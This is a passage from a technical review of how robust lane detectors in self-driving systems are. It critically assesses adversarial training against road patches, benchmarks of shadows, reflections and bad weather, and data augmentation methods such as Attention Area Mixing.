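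Work on distance estimation offers a solution. In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023), Cheng, Liang and colleagues trained networks that estimate distances from a single camera image. They computed how a flat picture of a car would look from random distances and angles, pasted it into street scenes, and optimized changes to the picture that caused errors across these views. Training reduced the average distance error from 6.08 meters to 0.25 meters when a tenth of the picture was altered. A follow-up, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), also adjusts for differences in lighting between the picture and the scene. The same projection works for a pattern on a flat road. However, a lane detector needs more precision, because an error of 25 centimeters is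 harmless when estimating the distance to another car but takes up most of the free space in a narrow lane.

The real lane lines also have to stay visible in the training images. If a patch covers a line that is still in the label, the detector can reduce its error only by predicting the line from context, for instance by always predicting straight lanes 3.6 meters wide. Such a detector would miss real curves and lane shifts at roadworks. Rao and colleagues similarly found that accuracy dropped significantly when patches covered essential features, so they kept patches out of the center of the image. For road patches, the software can redraw the lines on top of the pattern, as the DRP attack does.

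Some detectors, like the one in the 2019 OpenPilot, have a memory, which during an attack holds information from frames the network has already misread. Training on single attacked images with a clean memory would never expose the network to a corrupted memory, so these detectors would need training on short sequences of attacked frames.

### Three studies of lanes and lane keeping

Results for lane detection itself come from three recent studies. The table shows what their abstracts report.

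| | Graz, 2025 | Beihang, 2026 | Waterloo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part trained | Lane detector | Lane detector, with image cleaning | Steering network |
| Attack | Patch | Not named | Faint changes to the whole image |
| Measure | Attack success and accuracy | Accuracy and F-score on CULane | Attack success and time to failure |
| New attack on the trained model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
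| Benign result | Accuracy not compromised, no figures | None | None |

*Securing the Lane*, a study from Graz, is the most directly relevant because it trained lane detectors and attacked them with patches. It reports that adversarial training significantly reduced attack success in the MetaDrive simulator. Blazevic and colleagues had called the benefit of adversarial training "questionable" a year earlier, so the result is a useful correction if it holds up.

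The result could come from extra training on MetaDrive images rather than from robustness to patches. The detectors in the 2024 study were trained on CULane's photographs, and Blazevic and colleagues found that they misdetected some lanes in MetaDrive even without an attack. If the 2025 study started from the same detectors, any further training on MetaDrive images would improve their lane detection there. A weak patch is probably less able to overturn clearer detections, so attack success could fall even if the detector learned nothing about patches. A detector trained for equally long on clean MetaDrive images would serve as a control.

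The sample may also be small. The 2024 success rate for ERFNet, 20.69%, fits 6 of 29, 12 of 58 or 18 of 87 scenarios. With 29 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 38%, so even a drop to half that rate could be due to chance. ResNet-50's rate of 98% could fall much further, which would make a drop easier to distinguish from chance.

A new attack would also have to be strong enough to reveal a weak defense. Rao and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on patches from 25-step attacks. Its error rate was 18% under a new attack with 100 steps, 38% with 500 and 57% with 1,000. A lane study with similar results would have reported a good defense if it had stopped at 100 steps. Researchers can avoid this error by adding steps and restarts until the attack's success rate stops rising.

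*A multi-dimensional collaborative strategy for Robust lane detection under AI safety consideration* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with two other measures. Its Multi-Dimensional Collaborative Defense cleans the image block by block, weighting each block partly by how sensitive the detector is to it. It also trains the detector on images altered locally using the detector's gradients, and adjusts the weight of different scenes during training to cover varied light and road conditions. On CULane, the defense improved detection accuracy by 27.3% on average compared with undefended models.

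Bai and colleagues don't say in the abstract whether the 27.3% gain is in percentage points or relative. If an undefended detector scored 50%, a gain in points would bring it to 77.3% and a relative gain to 63.7%. A gain in points is possible only if the undefended average was below 72.7%, which would be plausible under attack. The abstract also doesn't include the name of an attack, so the figure can't be compared with results for DRP patches.

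A second figure, an F-score up to 34% better than that of single defenses, applies to conditions such as crowded traffic and low light. These are ordinary categories of CULane's test images, and the gain there may come from the adjusted scene weights. Bai and colleagues apparently tested the parts separately, since they compare their method with single defenses, but the headline figures don't show how much adversarial training contributed. Both figures also measure lane detection on images, not driving performance. An attacker who knows the defense could also target the cleaning step, for instance by spreading a pattern over blocks that get little cleaning.

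*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* (Dinashi, 2026), the Waterloo study, measures how a system drives in the CARLA simulator. The system uses one network to mark the lane in the camera image and another to compute a steering angle from the image and the marked lane. Dinashi attacked each network with PGD and with a simpler one-step method, both of which made faint changes to the whole image.

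The steering network was more vulnerable than the lane detector. Attacks on it quickly made the car fail, whereas attacks on the lane detector needed much larger perturbations for a similar effect. Random noise hardly affected steering, but gradient-based perturbations of the same size increased the steering error by orders of magnitude. Dinashi therefore trained only the steering network adversarially. The network became much less sensitive to gradient-based attacks, and closed-loop safety improved consistently.

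This finding is evidence for adversarial training in lane keeping, but not for adversarial training of lane detectors, because the lane detector was unchanged. It is more relevant to newer systems that use networks to plan the path than to the 2019 OpenPilot, which had no steering network.

The test itself may also account for part of the lane detector's apparent strength. If only the lane detector receives the altered image, the steering network still has a clean one and can partly ignore a false lane. On a real road, both would see the same patch. One of Dinashi's setups also gives the steering network the altered image, and its results would be the best guide to the effect of a road patch, although faint changes to every pixel are a different attack from a patch.

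As of December 2026, no published study appears to give a success rate for DRP patches optimized again against an adversarially trained lane detector.

### Does ordinary driving get worse?

Whole-image training usually makes a network less accurate on clean images. In face recognition tests by Wu and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 90.6% when training allowed changes of 16 gray levels, and to 80.9% at 32 levels. Lane detectors can lose accuracy because worn paint may be only 20 levels brighter than the asphalt, and a detector that has learned to ignore any change of that size will also miss the paint.

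Patch training could reduce accuracy on clean images less than training against changes to the whole image. Patches affect only part of the image, and a detector can tell a dirt stain from a worn line by its shape. Rao and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. Their most robust classifier had an error rate of 8.8% on clean photographs, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training, and the rates for traffic signs were equal at 2.7%. They suspect that images with patches look so different from clean ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images. Half of each training batch was also clean. Cheng and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy in distance estimation.

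Metzen and colleagues measured a 4-point gain in clean accuracy on their photographs, but it probably won't carry over to lane detectors. Two weaker kinds of patch training, which gave almost no robustness, also raised clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points, so most of the gain seems to come from the variety that patches add to the training images. That variety helps a network that has memorized its training set, and a network with 55% accuracy on 200 categories may well have done so.

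Patch training can also reduce accuracy on clean images. After Wu and colleagues trained a network with rectangles, its accuracy across all 16 kinds of sign fell from 98.7% to about 95%. A test restricted to stop signs would have missed this loss, because the network still recognized every clean stop sign.

How much adversarial training harms normal lane detection should also depend on the attack. Dirt stains differ from lane lines, but the stripes of sunlight in the shadow study were as wide as real lines and nearly parallel to the road. A detector trained to reject such stripes might also reject real lines, especially temporary ones at roadworks.

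Of the three lane studies, only *Securing the Lane* claims in its abstract that adversarial training did not reduce accuracy. This is plausible for training with adversarial patches, but if the detectors had not previously been trained on MetaDrive images, the extra training could have raised their accuracy there enough to hide a loss. Accuracy on the CULane photographs they were originally trained on would be a better check.

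Testing whether adversarial training worsens driving when there is no attack takes many drives. Suppose the car leaves its lane in 5% of attack-free drives with the original detector and in 10% with the adversarially trained one. With separate drives for each version, a test would need more than 400 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same clips would reduce that number, and choosing clips with curves, forks and faded paint would test the detector where its performance is most likely to drop.

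## Benchmarks of shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic

Shadows, wet asphalt and old repairs are part of everyday driving, while most cars will never cross an optimized road patch. Several benchmarks measure how well lane detectors work under natural disturbances, and they contain far more images than any study of road patches. How useful they are for understanding attacks depends on what they change in the image and how they choose the change.

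### Corruptions, illusions and patches

The oldest benchmarks of this kind degrade the whole image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied 15 corruptions to object detectors at five severity levels.

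Most such corruptions are short formulas. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) creates fog by blending a driving image $I$ with a cloudy white mask $M$:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + 255\,\alpha M, \qquad 0.4 \le \alpha \le 0.8$$

At $\alpha = 0.8$, a lane line that was 100 gray levels brighter than the asphalt is only 20 levels brighter. The formula reduces contrast equally at all distances, but real fog reduces it more for distant objects. If fog leaves 5% of the contrast at 100 meters, it leaves 74% at 10 meters and 17% at 60 meters. A uniform overlay can therefore make nearby lines too faint and distant ones too clear.

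The same study simulates motion blur by averaging each pixel with its neighbors over a row of 15 to 34 pixels. With the 1,000-pixel camera from the earlier examples, a lane line that is vertical in the image keeps 80% of its contrast at 10 meters and 20% at 40 meters under the mildest blur. The study simulates glare by adding a round bright spot to the image. Even the weakest spot turns asphalt with a pixel value of 100 almost pure white within 150 pixels of the spot's center, so any lane line there disappears.

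Corruptions like these make lane lines harder to see but rarely create anything that looks like one. An environmental illusion can create a false lane line in an otherwise clear image, as when sunlight through a railing casts a bright stripe along the road. A road patch also covers only part of the scene, but an attacker has computed its pattern to mislead a particular network.

### Averages and worst cases

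A benchmark of natural disturbances measures an average over the cases it contains, while an attacker looks for the single worst pattern. With $D$, $h$ and $\Delta$ standing for the deviation, the detector and the allowed patches as before, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim N}\, D(h, c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\delta \in \Delta} D(h, \delta)$$

Here $N$ is the benchmark's mix of natural cases $c$. If a car leaves its lane in 10 of 1,000 natural scenes, its failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who can reproduce the pattern from one of those 10 scenes may succeed every time.

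Even a perfect score would not rule out a successful patch. If the car passed 1,000 randomly chosen scenes without a failure, the true failure rate in such scenes would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only to patterns that occur about as often on the road as in the test. An optimized arrangement of thousands of gray stains practically never arises by chance, so the test would not measure how the car responds to one. Dinashi's steering network, for example, tolerated random noise but not optimized noise of the same size.

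A model that resists optimized changes may not resist natural ones. In the first LanEvil study, adversarial training with projected gradient descent lowered accuracy under environmental illusions by 1.45 points.

### How LanEvil simulates illusions

*LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the first benchmark for environmental illusions in lane detection. *LanEvil++*, presented by Zhang and colleagues in July 2026, has the same 14 illusion types and number of images. It adds two lane detectors and a set of video clips with questions for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words.

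| Category | Illusion types | Undisturbed test images | Disturbed test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tire marks, guard rails | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 2,051 | 6,441 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 4,600 | 17,000 |

The test set has 50,292 images in all, and another 40,000 undisturbed images serve for training.

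According to the 2026 paper, the researchers chose the illusions based on three kinds of evidence, which they combined into a danger level. American and British crash records list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views as contributing factors. Driving datasets show how common each pattern is, and OpenPilot logs show how often each one causes failures. However, the 2024 paper already used the same 14 types without mentioning crash records, so the ranking may have served mainly to justify an existing list.

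The images come from 94 editable scenes in the CARLA simulator. In each scene, the researchers change one factor and leave the rest alone:

- For road damage, they alter the road surface or add guard rails beside it.
- For traffic obstruction, they start with an empty road and add people, bicycles or vehicles that may hide the lines.
- For shadows, they change the brightness and angle of the light. A low sun gives long shadows, and strong midday light gives sharp edges.
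- For reflections, they add effects such as wet asphalt, driving into the sun, or streetlights at night in white or yellow, the usual colors of lane lines.

Each illusion has five severity levels. A simulated car drives through the scene with and without the illusion and records 50 to 300 consecutive images. Two groups of annotators mark the lane lines in every image, and a third group reviews the average of their annotations.

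The simulator draws the illusion as part of the road, so the illusion has the right perspective and stays in place as the car approaches. The undisturbed drive also provides a direct comparison. But neighboring frames of one drive look almost the same, so the 50,292 test images show closer to 94 separate situations and provide much less independent evidence than that many unrelated images would.

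### Results for seven detectors

Zhang and colleagues trained seven detectors on the undisturbed images, so the benchmark's illusions first appeared in the test. The table gives the average loss in percentage points. The F1 losses by category were calculated from the published scores.

| Category | Accuracy loss | F1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.96 | 7.20 |
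| Shadow | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflection | 6.95 | 13.39 |
| Average over detectors | 5.27 | 10.49 |

Shadows reduce accuracy the most, and the paper calls them the most disruptive illusion, but reflections reduce F1 slightly more than shadows do. Both differences are small enough that a different selection of scenes could reverse either ranking.

Severity affects performance much more than category does. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.51 points at severity level 1 and 19.07 points at level 5. F1 fell by 6.94 points at level 1 and 33.89 points at level 5.

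These figures don't fit an even mix of severities. If the loss at each of levels 2 to 4 is at least as large as at level 1, an even mix would give an average loss of at least $(4 \times 2.51 + 19.07)/5 = 5.82$ points, more than the reported 5.27. An average of 5.27 would require level 5 to make up no more than about a sixth of the disturbed images. The severity results may also include versions of the detectors that the overall average leaves out. In either case, the overall average mostly reflects mild illusions.

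### The smallest loss and the best remaining score

The next table shows results for four detectors that appeared earlier, as well as GANet (a keypoint model), BezierLaneNet (a curve-fitting model) and LaneFormer (a transformer).

| Detector | Accuracy, undisturbed | Accuracy, disturbed | Accuracy loss | F1, undisturbed | F1, disturbed | Share of F1 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneFormer | 89.98 | 84.69 | 5.29 | 86.11 | 75.68 | 88% |
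| CLRNet | 88.21 | 83.49 | 4.72 | 83.40 | 73.89 | 89% |
| GANet | 88.08 | 80.55 | 7.53 | 83.25 | 68.64 | 82% |
| LaneATT | 78.85 | 73.53 | 5.32 | 53.80 | 42.95 | 80% |
| BezierLaneNet | 75.52 | 70.00 | 5.52 | 47.95 | 39.49 | 82% |
| UltraFast | 69.90 | 65.45 | 4.44 | 31.65 | 23.57 | 74% |
| SCNN | 69.36 | 65.31 | 4.05 | 49.19 | 37.71 | 77% |

Illusions reduce SCNN's accuracy the least and GANet's the most, so SCNN is more robust by that measure. But GANet with illusions is still 11 points more accurate than SCNN without them, and in a car, accuracy on a disturbed road is more useful than a small loss of accuracy.

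*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* has separate measures for these two properties. Mean performance under corruption is the average disturbed score, and relative performance under corruption divides that average by the clean score:

$$\text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

SCNN keeps 94% of its clean accuracy and GANet keeps 91%, but SCNN keeps 77% of its clean F1 score, while GANet keeps 82%. SCNN's apparent robustness therefore depends on the metric. A weak detector's score also has less room to fall, because an illusion can't cause an error at a point the detector already gets wrong.

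The averages in the table are not all calculated the same way. Recalculating them from the four categories shows that the averages for LaneFormer and CLRNet weight every category equally, while those for the five older detectors give more weight to categories with more images, such as reflections. With equal weights, GANet's accuracy would fall from 89.1% on undisturbed roads to 82.1% on disturbed ones, a loss of 7.0 points. GANet would then be more accurate than CLRNet on undisturbed roads but still have the largest loss. The text of the 2026 paper also repeats the 2024 paper's statement that GANet is the best detector on clean images, although LaneFormer does better by either calculation.

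Under LanEvil's shadows, LaneATT lost 6.59 points of accuracy, UltraFast 6.27 and SCNN 4.95. These three detectors rank in the same order in Sato and Chen's results for drawn lines, possibly because both tests use false lines. The match may also be a coincidence, since SCNN lost the most of the three under shadows when measured by F1.

Zhang and colleagues also tested pairs of illusions on GANet, with 100 images per pair. Accuracy fell by 8.9 points on average, compared with 7.5 for single illusions, and they conclude that combinations make recognition moderately harder. The evidence for this is weak. Shadow and reflection together reduced accuracy by 9.2 points, less than shadows alone (9.6) or reflections alone (10.0) did in the main test. The pairs probably used different scenes or milder settings, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

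The scores of four vision-language models fell less. ChatGPT graded their answers to questions about driving scenes, and the average grade fell by 2.03 points out of 100. Traffic obstruction lowered it by 3.51 points and shadows by only 0.56. This doesn't show that such models find lanes more reliably, because many of the questions concern weather, other road users or what the car should do next, and a model can answer them correctly without knowing exactly where the lines are.

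### From the simulator to photographs

LanEvil's illusions are computer graphics, so the losses could differ on real roads. In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues selected 1,400 photographs of real illusions from their own drives, matched them with normal scenes, and tested a LaneATT model trained on TuSimple. Accuracy fell by 13.55 points for shadows, 12.84 for reflections, 8.61 for traffic obstruction and 7.48 for road damage.

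All four losses are larger than LaneATT's in the simulator, and shadows and reflections again do the most harm. This supports the general pattern, but the sizes of the losses can't be compared directly. The model tested on the photographs was a larger version of LaneATT trained on highway images, while the photographs came from both highways and city streets. The researchers also chose the photographs by hand and may have noticed striking illusions more easily.

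Training on simulated images carries over to photographs fairly well. A LaneATT model trained only on LanEvil's simulated images had an F1 of 91.56 on TuSimple's test images, compared with 96.77 for a model trained on TuSimple itself. On CULane, the scores were 69.32 and 76.68. One hundred people rated the naturalness of the simulated images at 3.89 on a five-point scale and that of real images at 3.98. These checks cover the images as a whole, so they don't establish that a simulated tire mark or puddle misleads a detector as much as a real one would.

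### What happens to the car

For closed-loop tests, Zhang and colleagues ran OpenPilot through eight of the CARLA scenes, two from each category, five times each. They counted an illusion as successful if it moved the car more than 0.285 meters sideways within 2.5 seconds. In one run with tire marks, the car hit a wall. Road damage, which had reduced the seven detectors' accuracy the least, met the criterion in 92.31% of frames.

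That percentage is hard to interpret as a failure rate because it counts frames instead of drives, which also means it can't be compared with the success rates for DRP patches. The 0.285-meter limit, meant for narrow local roads, is the stricter of the two used for DRP patches. The car also started only 5 to 10 meters before the illusion, so part of its deviation may come from OpenPilot finding the middle of the lane. Measuring that part would require comparison with undisturbed runs, but the main results give a rate for such runs only with LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model.

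LMDrive exceeded the limit in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% without, a gap large enough to suggest a real effect. But eight scenes with five runs each make 40 runs, and 11.25% of 40 is 4.5, so the researchers must have counted something other than 40 complete runs per condition.

The 2024 study also tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which stopped in six of eight scenes with illusions. A success rate based only on lateral deviation would not count these stops as failures.

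The physical trials used small robot cars on a model road. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four of the simulated routes, cast shadows with adjustable lamps and imitated road damage with textured patches. A JetBot, a two-wheeled robot with one camera, used LaneATT to steer and completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A LIMO PRO robot controlled by vision-language models completed 23 of 40 runs without illusions and 4 of 40 with them.

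The JetBot's result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 64% to 91% without illusions and 11% to 38% with them. The published counts don't separate shadows from road damage, so we can't tell which did more harm.

The JetBot's steering was much cruder than a car's. Every half second, the software located the center of the detected lane in the image. The robot drove straight if that point was in the central fifth of the image width and turned otherwise. (In the paper's description, the robot turns right when the lane is on the left, which is presumably a mistake.) A false line that moved the lane center from 59% to 61% of the image width would trigger a turn, while a shift from 42% to 58% would change nothing. OpenPilot's controller adjusts the angle gradually, so it would respond quite differently. The robot also moved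 at only 0.2 m/s and failed in a fifth of its undisturbed runs. The trials confirm that natural-looking patterns can disrupt closed-loop driving with a physical camera, but they don't measure how often cars would fail.

### Snow, fog and darkness

LanEvil leaves out most bad weather, and the older lane datasets have little of it. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) considers CULane and TuSimple no longer suitable because their roads and conditions are too uniform. It recommends BDD100K, a large and varied driving dataset, for adverse weather. *Lane Departure Accident Prevention in Foggy Conditions* (2025) introduces FoggyLane, a dataset made for fog. OpenLane, a dataset for detecting lanes in three dimensions, has 200,000 frames with five types of weather. *Rethinking Lanes and Points in Complex Scenarios for Monocular 3D Lane Detection* (2025) reports separate OpenLane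 scores for extreme weather and night.

*HG-Lane* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models to turn ordinary CULane photographs into scenes with snow, rain, fog, night or dusk. The original edges and marked lane lines guide the models, so the lines stay in place and need no new labels. The benchmark has 5,000 images for each of the five conditions and 5,000 normal ones.

CLRNet trained on 3,500 normal images had an F1 of 83.01 in normal conditions, 58.54 in fog and 46.08 in snow. Training on six times as many normal images raised the normal score to 87.28 and the snow score to 51.79, but the night score fell from 70.09 to 62.67.

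They also collected 200 real photographs per condition. The next table compares F1 on the generated images after the larger training run with F1 on the photographs for a model trained on the same amount of CULane data.

| Condition | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 51.79 | 35.41 |
| Rain | 71.48 | 74.78 |
| Fog | 58.31 | 50.00 |
| Night | 62.67 | 22.47 |
| Dusk | 75.62 | 20.77 |

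Generated rain and fog seem to be reasonable substitutes for real rain and fog, but generated night and dusk look far too easy. Part of the difference between generated and real images may come from different cameras and roads, but the study has no real photographs in normal conditions to show how much. The generation method could also make the images easier because it preserves the lane lines, so it can't represent paint hidden by darkness or snow.

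*SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for detecting lanes when snow covers the paint. The dataset has 80,000 CARLA frames of German rural roads, 20,000 in summer and 20,000 at each of three snow levels. At the highest level, neither asphalt nor lane lines are visible. Among models trained on summer images, SCNN's accuracy fell from 0.92 in summer to 0.04 in deep snow. UltraFast's accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.62, and its score on the Lane Safety Metric there was still 0.94 out of 1.

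The lane lines were no more visible to UltraFast than to SCNN. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that every road in the dataset has two lanes of fixed width, so UltraFast could learn the layout in summer and predict it in winter. Relying on a learned layout is useful on such roads, and human drivers do something similar, but it would mislead the car where a lane widens, splits or ends. The benchmark's roads vary too little to reveal this problem.

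The benchmarks overlap very little:

| Benchmark | Source | Disturbances | Measure of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LanEvil++ | CARLA | Shadows, reflections, road damage, traffic | Closed loop in eight scenes, robot cars |
| HG-Lane | Altered photographs | Snow, rain, fog, night, dusk | None |
| SnowyLane | CARLA | Three levels of snow cover | Safety score without a drive |
| OpenLane | Real drives | Weather and night | None |
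| OpenLKA | Production cars | Rain, glare, worn markings | Actual lane position |

None of these benchmarks includes optimized patches. To learn whether a defense against patches also helps or hurts in bad weather, a developer would have to run the same defended detector on several of them and on the DRP scenarios.

### Worn markings and production cars

*OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these collections that records how commercial systems behave. The researchers drove rental cars from major carmakers around Tampa, Florida, with lane keeping switched on, and recorded video and the cars' internal messages. The dataset covers more than 130 hours and includes thunderstorms, glare, and faded or missing lines. The systems had trouble with faint markings and with lines that contrasted poorly with the pavement. The cars also left their lanes unintentionally at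 merges, splits and intersections.

In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the more difficult drives from this collection to check whether cars warn their drivers when lane detection deteriorates. They analyzed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. For each second, they compared the lane status on the dashboard with the confidence of OpenPilot's network, which processed views of the same road but did not steer the car.

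OpenPilot's confidence was low in 8% of seconds on clear markings, 13% on faded ones, 18% on low-contrast ones and 24% on partly hidden ones. None of these differences was statistically significant after adjustment for speed, traffic and other conditions. The dashboard results were less consistent. Hyundai and Honda dashboards showed a lost lane more often on faded markings than on clear ones, while Toyota dashboards showed one less often.

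In half of the periods when OpenPilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the dashboard never showed a problem. The share was 50% for Toyota, 54% for Hyundai and 10% for the single Honda model. When the driver was also not steering, the car's position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane. OpenPilot's confidence can be wrong, and a car's own camera may detect a line that OpenPilot misses. But the wider variation suggests that the car was controlled less well in many of the periods when the dashboard showed no problem.

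The same data suggest that the defense by Jiao and colleagues, which intervenes and may brake when OpenPilot's confidence drops, could do so without an attack. A low-confidence rate of 8% on clear markings amounts to almost five minutes per hour. Yang and colleagues used difficult drives, so the rate should be lower in ordinary driving. Their threshold and OpenPilot version may also differ from those in the defense. Running the defense's trigger on the recordings would show how often it would brake without an attack.

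## Data augmentation and training on hard examples

Developers can try to make a lane detector more robust to shadows, tire marks and worn paint by training it on images that contain them. Data augmentation alters ordinary training images but, unlike adversarial training, does not optimize the changes against the current model. It takes much less compute than adversarial training because each altered image needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The lane labels matter as much as the images, because the detector learns to ignore a false line that appears in an image but not in its label.

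### What happens to the lane labels

Some augmentations move the lane lines, so the labels have to move too. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (Lian, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) warped CULane images to imitate a camera that looks toward the car's wheels, and applied the same warp to the labeled points. It also used AI models to fill in the road hidden by the recording car's hood. One of these models often produced artifacts, including spurious lane markings. If such a marking has no label, the detector learns to ignore something that looks just like paint.

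*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) introduced cutout, which covers a randomly placed square of the image with a uniform color. In that paper, the square has a fixed size and may extend beyond the edge of the image. The lane labels stay the same, so the detector has to continue lines across the gap. The square's edges aren't labeled as lanes, which could teach the detector to ignore the straight edge of a road repair. But if the square hides an entire line, the detector can only infer the line's position from the rest of the scene, and may come to rely on a standard lane layout.

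Color augmentation usually changes the hue, saturation and brightness of the whole image without changing the labels. This makes exact color a less reliable cue, so the detector might stop mistaking the yellow reflection of a streetlight for a yellow line. It should do little against DRP stains, which are gray. If brightness rises by 20%, asphalt goes from 60 to 72 and a stain from 110 to 132, so the stain stands out as clearly as before.

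Copy-paste inserts part of one image into another. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) studies it for networks that outline individual objects. In a road image, a pasted car would hide part of a line whose label stays in place, and a pasted guard rail could teach the detector to ignore long, bright objects beside the road. The method becomes risky when the pasted piece contains lane paint, because the detector learns to ignore real paint if the piece has no label. Copyout, from *Improved Image Augmentation for Convolutional Neural Networks by Copyout and CopyPairing* (2019), copies a random square from another training image, so on road images it would often include a piece of a line. CutMix, which *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tests on street scenes, mixes the labels as well, so a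 lane detector would learn to report the pasted piece of line.

MixUp, introduced in *mixup* (2017), blends two whole images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)x_1, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_0 + (1-\lambda)y_1$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the images, $y_0$ and $y_1$ their labels, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7, and each image has one line of pixel value 200 on asphalt of 100. The blend has a line of 170 where the first image had one and a line of 130 where the second did. A segmentation model can learn from labels of 0.7 and 0.3 at those pixels. But if the labels are coordinates, say columns 400 and 600, their weighted average is column 460, where there is no line. A detector that outputs coordinates needs both lines as separate labels with different weights. MixUp could make a detector less confident about faint lines,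 which is useful when they are reflections in the windshield but harmful when they are worn paint.

### Imitating shadows, glare and traffic

General-purpose augmentation often fails on lanes, according to Lian and colleagues. A more specialized approach is to imitate real road conditions. *Dynamic Data Augmentation Based on Imitating Real Scene for Lane Line Detection* (2023) adds three effects to randomly chosen training images without changing their labels: translucent dark shapes at the sides of the road, bright ellipses like glare, and boxes the size and color of vehicles. The table shows F1 on CULane's real test photographs. The comparison method, a lane-adapted version of RandAugment, applies randomly chosen standard image changes.

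| Test images | No added augmentation | RandAugment | Imitated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| Shadow | 71.8 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| Dazzling light | 69.8 | 68.7 | 69.8 |
| Crowded | 74.7 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Curve | 60.8 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| No painted line | 50.9 | 50.5 | 49.5 |

The 1.6-point gain in shadow is weak evidence that the detector learned to cope with shadows, because adding only the artificial shadows raised the shadow score by just 0.1 points. Artificial glare alone raised the score for dazzling light by 0.2 points and the score for curves by 2.9, and vehicle boxes alone slightly lowered the score for crowded roads. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from greater variety in the training images, or from chance differences between training runs.

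The researchers attribute the drop on roads without painted lines to missing labels in the test set, since a detector loses points for finding a line that the annotators left out. All three effects mainly hide real lines, so they give the detector practice at finding barely visible lines rather than at rejecting false ones.

### Attention Area Mixing

Attention Area Mixing (AAM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the 2024 LanEvil study, uses the detector's own mistakes to decide what to paste. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended it to AAM++. The method has five steps:

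1. It selects hard examples, which are images on which the detector's accuracy is below the dataset's average. The 2024 version also allowed a below-average F1.
2. It computes an attention map $M$ for each hard example, which estimates how strongly each part of the image affects the result.
3. It blurs the map and marks high-attention areas, where the blurred map $M'$ is above 0.6. AAM++ also marks low-attention areas, where $M'$ is at most 0.4.
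4. It discards small areas, compares the rest with the true lane lines, and cuts out a rectangle around each area that overlaps too little with them.
5. It blends a randomly chosen rectangle into each training image. High-attention pieces go into low-attention areas, and low-attention pieces into high-attention areas.

The attention map builds on Grad-CAM++, an established method for showing which parts of an image a network relies on. In that method's usual form, it is

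$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_k = \sum_{u,v} \alpha^k_{uv}\;\mathrm{relu}\Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^k_{uv}}\Big)$$

$A^k$ is one of the network's feature maps, a coarse grid of responses to some visual pattern. The weight $w_k$ measures how much that pattern matters, the factors $\alpha$ weight the positions in the grid, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula printed in the 2024 paper sums over all positions, which would produce a single number instead of a map. Zhang and colleagues take the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, so positive values mark responses that would increase the error if they got stronger.

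The fourth step produces the set of rectangles

$$\mathbb{R} = \{\mathrm{MBR}(r) : r \in \mathbb{A},\ \mathrm{overlap}(r, G) < \theta\}$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ contains the remaining areas, $G$ the true lanes, $\theta$ is the overlap limit, and MBR stands for minimum bounding rectangle.

Suppose a detector's accuracy on four images is 95%, 90%, 85% and 50%. The average is 80%, so only the last image is below average and counts as a hard example. Its attention map has values of 0.9 along the true left line, 0.8 along a bright seam in the asphalt, and 0.2 elsewhere, so the 0.6 threshold keeps the line and the seam. The area around the line overlaps 75% with the true lane, while the area around the seam overlaps 5%. With the overlap cutoff $\theta$ at 20%, the method cuts out only the seam. It then blends the seam into an empty stretch of road in the first image. At the paper's mixing ratio of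 0.5, a seam pixel of 160 on asphalt of 100 becomes 130. The first image's lane labels don't change, so the detector's error rises whenever it reports the seam as a line.

In this example, AAM trains the detector to ignore a pattern that has misled it. AAM falls between ordinary augmentation and adversarial training because the detector's mistakes determine which pieces to paste, but no optimizer changes the pieces to make them more misleading.

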